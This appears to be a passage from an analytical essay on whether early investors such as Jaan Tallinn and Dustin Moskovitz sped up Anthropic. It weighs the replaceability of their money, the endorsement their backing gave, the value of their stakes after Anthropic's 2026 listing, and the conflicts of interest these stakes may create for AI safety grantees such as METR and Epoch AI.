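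All of these stories make the investor telling them look cleverer, because everyone else said no. Tallinn has another reason to believe his version, because it would mean he didn't speed Anthropic up. He could still be right that the founders preferred investors who weren't mainly after profit. But if Midha's account is accurate, they were at least willing to talk to 22 firms that were mainly after profit.

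The answer depends heavily on the year. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Clark described a "recent fervor" among venture capitalists for generative AI in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. Forbes reported that most traditional firms were wary of Anthropic even then, and that the $450 million round led by Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital that May was the exception. Tallinn's description of well-known founders who can always raise money fits 2025 much better than 2021.

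Anthropic's first-year spending isn't public, so the runway calculation is rougher than the one for OpenAI. The $124 million Series A lasted about a year, until the company raised $580 million. If nobody had replaced the first round, Anthropic might have lost up to about a year. An even chance of replacement reduces the expected loss to six months, and a 90% chance reduces it to about five weeks. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research supplied only part of the Series A, so their share of the effect is smaller.

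The second round was nearly five times as large as the Series A, but $500 million of it came from FTX. The remaining $80 million was less than the whole Series A, and some of it came from Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, who had both invested before. The round's size is therefore weak support for Tallinn's claim that the money was easy to find. Until Google invested, Anthropic depended heavily on people in or near one small movement. Any one of them might have been replaceable, but the replacement money would probably have come from the same group.

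### What another investor couldn't supply

When Tallinn invested in a lab, others could see that a person famous for fearing AI had looked at the company and decided to back it. A venture capitalist's money would have bought as much computing power, but without that endorsement. Hoffman made this point about OpenAI in 2017, and it applies even if other investors could have replaced every dollar.

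A LessWrong user argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse the company, and that this endorsement therefore accounts for a very large part of Anthropic's value. Tallinn says only that some help with early recruiting is plausible. Nobody seems to have surveyed the early employees to find out.

The user may be exaggerating. Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 and left OpenAI partly over safety, which already gave them a good reputation, and they had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's investment strengthened that reputation, but a researcher who worried about AI would have heard of Anthropic and probably thought well of it even if he had not invested.

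An endorsement can also quieten critics. Another LessWrong user argued that Open Philanthropy's grant helped to turn effective altruists from possible opponents of OpenAI into people who mostly kept their doubts private and often went to work there. The user thought the grant was a major cause, but couldn't say whether it was enough by itself. The user also suspected that Altman had seen the movement as a threat and had set out to win it over. That is harder to believe. Someone replied that Altman was then the board's co-chair and two years away from becoming chief executive, and an organisation can benefit from an endorsement without having planned to get it.

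Investors may also avoid criticising the companies they fund. The user who stressed Anthropic's early staff also claimed that a company will leave critical investors out of later funding rounds, and that investors usually understand they shouldn't criticise it. Tallinn and Moskovitz are partial counterexamples, since both have criticised Anthropic in public. But Tallinn is not known to have done so before his second investment.

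### Why Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which he says valued the company at $1 billion. He has explained why in several comments on LessWrong. After reading "The Big Blob of Compute", a private document in which Dario Amodei set out his thinking about AI, he doubted that the people in charge would be careful enough. Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and the related rationalist community, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval.

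Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people like him to hold it to account, but the terms made that seem less likely. As he remembers them, the smaller investors would have put their money into a separate company that held the shares for all of them. Its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have cast the votes. Anthropic's side told Dai that this arrangement was common among start-ups. He thinks that was true, but he knew of arrangements that pass the votes on to the investors, and Anthropic hadn't chosen one.

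He describes a different offer from the one Tallinn had, since Tallinn led the round and could argue for a director. Anthropic offered small investors a possible profit but no say, so the argument for investing to gain influence didn't apply to them.

Another user told Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that this wasn't an endorsement. The user argued that the sum was trivial to Anthropic, that the founders would have become just as rich without it, and that refusing looked like the start of a "purity spiral", in which people compete to seem ever more principled. This is the replaceability argument again. It is sound about the money but weaker about endorsement, because far more people see a list of investors than read the reservations one of them has posted on a forum.

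Refusing to invest wasn't much of a signal either, at least at first. Dai declined in 2021 and thinks he didn't mention it publicly until 2023, because it had seemed bad manners to discuss views he had learned from a private document. Anthropic could announce its investors, but nobody published a list of those who declined, so a researcher choosing a job in 2021 would have seen Tallinn's approval without knowing about Dai's doubts.

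Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of several hundred times his money, which he could have given away. He said he didn't, because he thought well-meaning people often make things worse and found it hard to identify anyone he could fund with confidence that the result would be good. He had often regretted his past attempts. His position is consistent, but it persuades only people who share his doubts about those he could have funded.

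### Could the donors have refused together?

Remmelt Ellen, whose post about Anthropic's history prompted Tallinn's comments in 2025, thought Tallinn was asking about the wrong choice. Ellen argued that if Tallinn and Moskovitz had declined, and the wider community had decided against supporting Anthropic, the company could have lost much of its base. He admitted that this would have alienated the founders and given up influence and profit, but he still thought it would have been better to agree not to help another AGI company get started.

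An invented example shows the difference between one refusal and many. Suppose ten worried donors are each considering putting $12 million into a lab. If one drops out, there is a 95% chance that the other nine or somebody else will fill the gap, so each donor calculates that investing adds only an expected $600,000 to the lab's funding. Their estimates total $6 million. But if all ten drop out, the lab has to raise $120 million from people who don't share their outlook. Suppose it has an even chance of raising all of it and otherwise raises nothing. Then the ten donors together add an expected $60 million, ten times the total of their separate estimates.

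Each of the ten donors is right about his own decision. But he assumes the others will give, and their money makes his replaceable. A donor who wants a rule for everyone in his position should therefore ask how easily the lab could replace the whole group's money.

Tallinn replied that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without him and Moskovitz. Ellen largely accepted this, writing that venture capitalists were probably interested enough by then for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway. Ellen may have conceded too easily. If Midha's count is even roughly right, Anthropic would have struggled to raise that much from ordinary investors in 2021, and it could have been delayed or left smaller if Tallinn and Moskovitz had both refused to invest.

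A joint refusal would have had other problems. Bankman-Fried might not have joined it, and one donor with $500 million could have undone it a year later. If venture capitalists had filled the gap, they would probably have pressed Anthropic for a product sooner, which the founders wanted to avoid. Refusing makes the most sense if you think it would have been worth losing a friendly Anthropic to get a smaller, later one.

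### Are donors' decisions linked?

Tallinn conceded that his critics had a point about policy, citing functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. On this view, when he decides to invest, he is in effect also deciding for similar donors, even if they never speak to one another. He noted that his policy did resemble those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

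Dai disagreed, although the criticism was partly based on his own refusal. He had proposed a related theory himself, but he said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice. His best guess was that human decisions are hardly linked in this way. People differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and whom they trust, so one person's choices might be truly linked to those of hardly anyone except copies of that person in other possible universes. He preferred ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

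Tallinn answered that he used the term loosely to mean thinking about policies rather than single acts, and that he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group. Their history suggests they didn't, because both had worried about AI for years and had the chance to back Anthropic in the same round, yet they made opposite choices. If even their choices weren't linked, Tallinn could have inferred little from his own refusal about what other donors would do.

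Ellen's proposal doesn't depend on any such link, however. It requires only that donors talk to each other and agree, which the main ones were well placed to do. According to Ellen, Moskovitz invested on Karnofsky's advice. The person Tallinn chose as director worked for Karnofsky. The group could have decided in a few phone calls whether to fund another frontier lab, though Karnofsky, given his marriage, could hardly have argued against Anthropic himself.

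## Have the stakes paid for safety work, and do they compromise it?

Tallinn can also argue that, even if his money helped Anthropic grow, he spends the proceeds on making AI safe. He told his critics on LessWrong in 2025 that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. Shares in a leading lab are also likely to be worth most in that case, so he would have the most to give when safety work was most urgent.

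Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety research. If he gives it away at once, it pays for $1 million of research whatever happens to AI. If he buys shares in an AI lab instead and AI takes off, the shares might rise 300-fold and pay for $300 million of research. If AI stalls, he may lose everything, but the research would also matter less.

The example leaves out any harm the investment does. Remmelt Ellen asked Tallinn whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition it encouraged. Tallinn answered that uncertainty about whether one is helping or hurting "sucks", and that it often comes up when people assess grants for him.

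This defence applies mainly to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy received no shares for the $30 million it gave OpenAI, and Tallinn's 1% of DeepMind would have brought him only a few million dollars when Google bought the company.

### What are the Anthropic stakes worth?

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that they closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing so far. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at about $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale bought extra shares. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so the company may have received slightly less than these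 totals.

Moskovitz and Tuna haven't published the size of their holding. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued it at $500 million when they moved it into a non-profit in early 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, so the stake was probably about 0.8% of the company. At the first day's closing price, 0.8% would be worth about $10 billion. But Anthropic has issued many new shares since March 2025, and if these diluted the stake by a quarter to a third, it would be worth $7 billion to $8 billion. It could also be worth more than either estimate if the $500 million figure was based on an older, lower valuation of the company.

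The only figure for Tallinn is an upper limit, his total wealth, which was estimated at about $18 billion on the day of the listing.

### How much have the funders given?

Tallinn does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to groups working on threats to humanity's survival. By Ellen's count, its grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on the fund's list, which would bring his 2024 total to about $80 million.

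Good Ventures gives far more, but mostly to other causes. Its charitable payments rose from $168 million in the year ending June 2021 to $377 million in the year ending June 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the couple's total giving through the foundation at more than $5 billion. Much of this pays for work in poor countries. In 2024 the largest shares of the foundation's development funding went to health, clean water and sanitation, and industry and innovation, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*.

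The best available figures for AI safety funding come from Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled reference page. It lists about $50 million in technical AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, or $63.6 million on a broader count, which is perhaps a sixth of what Good Ventures paid out for all causes. It also lists more than $600 million in donations by the couple in 2025, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the Anthropic shares they gave up.

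Grants for AI work appear to have grown since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists its larger grants in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second grant alone is more than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety in 2024.

The table compares giving in 2024 with the value of the stakes at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading.

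| Funder | Value of the Anthropic stake | Giving in 2024 | Giving as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | At most about $18 billion | $41 million through the fund, about $80 million in all | At least 0.2%, or 0.4% with his other giving |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | About $7 billion to $10 billion | $50 million to $64 million for AI safety | 0.5% to 0.9% |

These percentages make the funders look less generous than they were, because the shares were worth far less in 2024. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to between 10% and 13% of the couple's stake at its early 2025 valuation of $500 million. Tallinn's $80 million would have been about 9% of the fortune Kahn reported for him in 2019.

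The larger problem for this defence is that the Anthropic shares probably paid for very little of the giving. Good Ventures already had $7.9 billion in June 2024, before the couple moved their shares, and Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook. When Ellen asked why some worthwhile grants had gone unfunded, Tallinn explained that the fund combines several people's estimates of how much good each extra dollar would do at each charity, so there is no fixed cutoff below which a good project gets nothing. He also said that the price of cryptocurrency and the difficulty of selling his investments limited what he could give, which suggests that his giving had depended more on cryptocurrency than on Anthropic.

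The shares could pay for much more in future. Good Ventures paid out just under 5% of its assets in the year to June 2024. At that rate, Moskovitz and Tuna's stake would fund about $330 million to $490 million of grants a year, five to eight times Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024. But nobody has promised to spend all of that money on AI safety, and if the couple divided it as they did their earlier giving, most would go to other causes.

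Anthropic got its money before safety work did. Its listing raised nearly 900 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy together gave for safety in 2024. Dollars are an imperfect measure, since a safety researcher costs much less than a data centre, and other investors supplied nearly all of the money raised. But the safety work an early stake will fund must be weighed against the fact that the stake helped build a company that can now raise far more than the stake will ever yield.

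### Will the money come in time?

A stake in a private company is hard to turn into grants because the shares have no public market and the company can usually restrict who buys them. Someone asked Tallinn in 2025 whether he had taken any profit from Anthropic, and how likely he was to do so before AI transformed or destroyed the world. He didn't say whether he had sold anything, but he agreed that illiquidity was a big constraint and conceded that investing first and giving later "does not work too well" if powerful AI comes very soon.

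That is a serious concession, because he had also argued that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly. His policy works best if AI advances fast enough to make the shares valuable but slowly enough for him to sell them, find good projects and wait for results. In December 2026 he spoke of possible extinction within a few years, so by his own reckoning he may not have much time left to do that.

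The listing will help, but not immediately, because early holders often have to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some months after a company goes public. In August, The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* relayed a report that Anthropic was considering lock-ups longer than the customary 180 days. A 180-day lock-up from the first day of trading would end in mid-May 2027, six years after the Series A. Charities would then need time to hire people and do the research. Anthropic let its founders sell some shares in the offering itself, but Tallinn isn't known to have sold any.

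The price can also fall while holders wait. By the afternoon of the second day, the shares had dropped from about $97 to $85. Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake lost roughly $1 billion in value, more than ten times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in all of 2024.

FTX had to sell its Anthropic shares early. According to Fortune (2025), its administrators sold them for $884 million in 2024 and used the money to repay customers. None of the proceeds went to the several efforts to reduce AI risk that Bankman-Fried had backed. If FTX had kept its original 8%, the stake would have been worth about $100 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, or about $50 billion if new shares had halved its percentage. The sale shows that large holders could find buyers while Anthropic was still private, though a bankrupt company has a stronger claim to others' cooperation than an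 investor who wants to make grants.

With hindsight, investing first and donating later was a very good way to raise money for safety. People who invested in the first round made several hundred times their money. At that return, even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selling in time, they could have expected to give away more by investing than by donating at once. But nobody in 2021 could have counted on such a return. Early grants can also do things that later ones can't, however large, such as training people early enough that they are experienced researchers when the danger is greatest. Karnofsky gave a similar reason in 2017 for building up the field early.

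### What did the 2025 transfer change?

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit partly so they could put any large return back into philanthropy. Tuna also hoped the move would dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the non-profit, according to the New York Times account that Jacobine quotes.

The transfer stops them from profiting personally, so there is now much less reason to suspect that Moskovitz funded AI safety groups to make himself richer.

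But the couple already meant to give away most of their money, so personal profit was never the most important conflict of interest. Before the transfer, a rise in Anthropic's share price gave them more to spend on causes they cared about. It still does, if they have a say in how the non-profit spends its money. A philanthropist who believes that more grants would save lives, or even the world, may want the price to rise just as much as someone who wants to keep the profit.

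Grant recipients have a similar interest, because a charity whose main donor holds Anthropic shares can expect a larger budget when Anthropic does well. The New York Times described Moskovitz as the biggest funder of non-profits devoted to AI safety, so this matters for the whole field. Some critics compare the arrangement to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. The institute's staff may be honest and the drugs may work, but the staff would find it harder to report that a drug had failed.

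The comparison is too harsh in one respect. A drug company chooses what to fund and wants its drugs to sell, whereas Anthropic doesn't control Moskovitz's giving, and he has said publicly that he wants Anthropic to slow down. A charity that criticised Anthropic might please him. A bigger risk than punishment from him is that the charity's staff would hesitate, perhaps without noticing, to recommend something that could halve their future funding.

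### Does Good Ventures live off Anthropic?

kevinnbass (2026) made the boldest version of the charge in a September 2026 post on X calling for a Congressional investigation. He claimed that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, that the stock's value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that the organisations that depended on this money couldn't let Anthropic fail.

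The tax filings neither confirm nor refute this. The latest one on ProPublica covers the year to June 2024, months before the transfer, and its summary doesn't list individual holdings. The next filing could settle the matter. Until then, the claim depends on the assumption that Good Ventures is the non-profit that received the shares, which the couple's spokesman wouldn't confirm.

The foundation had $7.9 billion in June 2024. If the assumption is right, another $500 million in Anthropic shares would have been only about 6% of the total in early 2025. If those shares then rose to $7.7 billion, they would be 49% of the portfolio with everything else unchanged, or about 44% if the other assets had grown to $10 billion. The $7.7 billion figure also looks like $500 million multiplied by the rise in Anthropic's valuation, without adjusting for the new shares the company issued along the way.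 So "most of the portfolio" is possible, especially after the listing, but it was probably a slight exaggeration on the figures available in September.

If Anthropic became worthless tomorrow, the assets that Good Ventures held in June 2024 would cover its grants at that year's rate for about 21 years. Its grantees would lose the prospect of much bigger budgets, which is a real incentive, but they wouldn't have to shut down.

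*kevinnbass* treats warnings about AI as advertising for Anthropic and a step towards rules that would favour it. On this view, an alarming report about the company's models helps sell them and a reassuring one protects them, so no finding could count as independent. Some warnings may well help Anthropic this way, but several of the people who benefit most from its shares, or whose work Tallinn pays for, want governments to stop the training of new models, which would very probably lower the share price.

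### Does METR depend on it?

His main example was METR, a non-profit that tests whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Dario Amodei had proposed it as an outside evaluator, and kevinnbass wrote that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

METR, by contrast, says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by employees of the frontier labs or at their direction. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a programme housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other named supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, although its list ends with "many others". In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment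 Research Center, where METR began.

METR therefore doesn't appear to depend on Moskovitz's shares. Its donor list does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Tallinn's money has very probably reached it. Critics looking for a link between METR and an Anthropic fortune have a stronger case with Tallinn than with Moskovitz, but it is still weak, because Tallinn is one of many donors and did much of his giving before his shares were easy to sell.

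METR has closer ties to the labs than its list of donors suggests. Its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She said labs gave it free access to their models, both for evaluations and for its own research. METR was then also willing to accept donations from lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It has since ruled out such donations, but it still uses large amounts of free access. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw that access, which seems a more direct threat to METR's independence than a fall in Anthropic's share price.

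Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, which discloses in its biography of him that he has a financial interest, through his wife, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works on METR's technical staff. These ties show that METR can refuse a lab's money and still draw on the same small group of people as the labs and their early funders, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding. One forum user wrote that ties like these meant METR wasn't really independent, but added that he knew of no organisation better placed to do the job.

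### From the grantmaker to the lab

Two of the people who shaped Open Philanthropy's thinking about AI now work for Anthropic. One is Karnofsky, whom Anthropic had hired by February 2025, as Fortune reported. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of Anthropic's seven founders. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion on the second day of trading, so she would keep about $4 billion even after giving away the 80% that all seven have pledged.

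Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said he would help design Claude's character and the written principles that guide its behaviour. He had joined the grantmaker full-time in 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI, which have been summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He had also written about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their developers, and the new job gave him a chance to influence how one such system would behave.

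Carlsmith took the question of money more seriously than most. When a reader asked about the shares he would receive as an employee, he replied that the conflict was real, because people who influence a company's choices between safety and profit may lose a great deal of money by choosing safety. If the choice was whether to drop out of the race, they might lose nearly all the money they had at stake. He didn't want this to lead him to decisions that made a catastrophe more likely.

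He planned to accept the shares anyway, at least for now, and to keep asking himself and others whether he should give them up. One reason was that he could give the money away, and he thought many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic's staff hadn't refused their shares. He also wanted security, the freedom to change jobs or pay for his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He pointed out that refusing the shares wouldn't remove every bias, since an employee on a cash salary may still be reluctant to annoy their employer.

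Carlsmith wasn't sure what the general rule should be. A lab could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay as high as everyone else's. If it did neither, and safety researchers felt obliged to refuse shares, they would earn much less than the colleagues making the models more powerful, and some good people would choose that work instead. This is a fair point, but it is an argument for labs to change how they pay people, which Anthropic could do at any time.

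These moves also affect the people who stay. Even after a transfer of shares, someone assessing grants at Coefficient Giving may still have to judge a project that criticises Anthropic, knowing that former colleagues work there and that the company might one day hire them too.

### What protects the grantees?

The funders have said little about whether their stakes compromise the safety work they fund. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit, and Tallinn has several people assess his fund's grants. Most of the safeguards come from the organisations that receive the money. METR discloses any conflict it can't remove, and stresses on its donation page that it relies on a wide range of donors. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Readers can therefore see that Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, and allow for that when Epoch compares Anthropic's models with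 those of its rivals.

Carlsmith's old team tried to explain its reasoning so fully that someone who "didn't trust our staff or advisors" could still follow it and show where it went wrong. This may work better than disclosure. An evaluator can do the same by publishing its methods and results, and then its donors matter less. This is harder for grantmakers because they mostly choose what not to fund, and outsiders rarely see the projects they turned down.

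Tallinn's published priorities offer one check on his choices. He had asked for proposals on speed limits for AI, a committee that could veto dangerous projects, and a global off-switch, all of which might cost Anthropic's shareholders money. Ellen found the list too soft. He thought the schemes were so complicated that labs could go along with them and undermine them later, and he suggested paying for local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he passed the criticism on. An investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to ask for an off-switch, although he might prefer a distant international scheme to a campaign that could stop a data centre next year.

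The founders' pledges may soon make the problem larger. Their combined shares were worth about $142 billion on the second day of trading, so 80% would be about $114 billion, several times the stakes of Tallinn and Moskovitz together. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders may support many other causes. But Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's own figures gave a glimpse of enormous sums about to reach non-profits. METR's rule would prevent it from taking this money as long as the founders work at Anthropic. A group without such a rule could end up using the founders' money to evaluate their company.

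The simplest protection would be for the charities that hold Anthropic shares to sell them as soon as they can and invest in something else. Their grantees' budgets would then no longer rise and fall with the company, so the grantees would have no financial reason to hope that AI speeds up. But selling would also end the hedge that Tallinn gives as a reason for investing, because donors would no longer have more money to give if AI did speed up.
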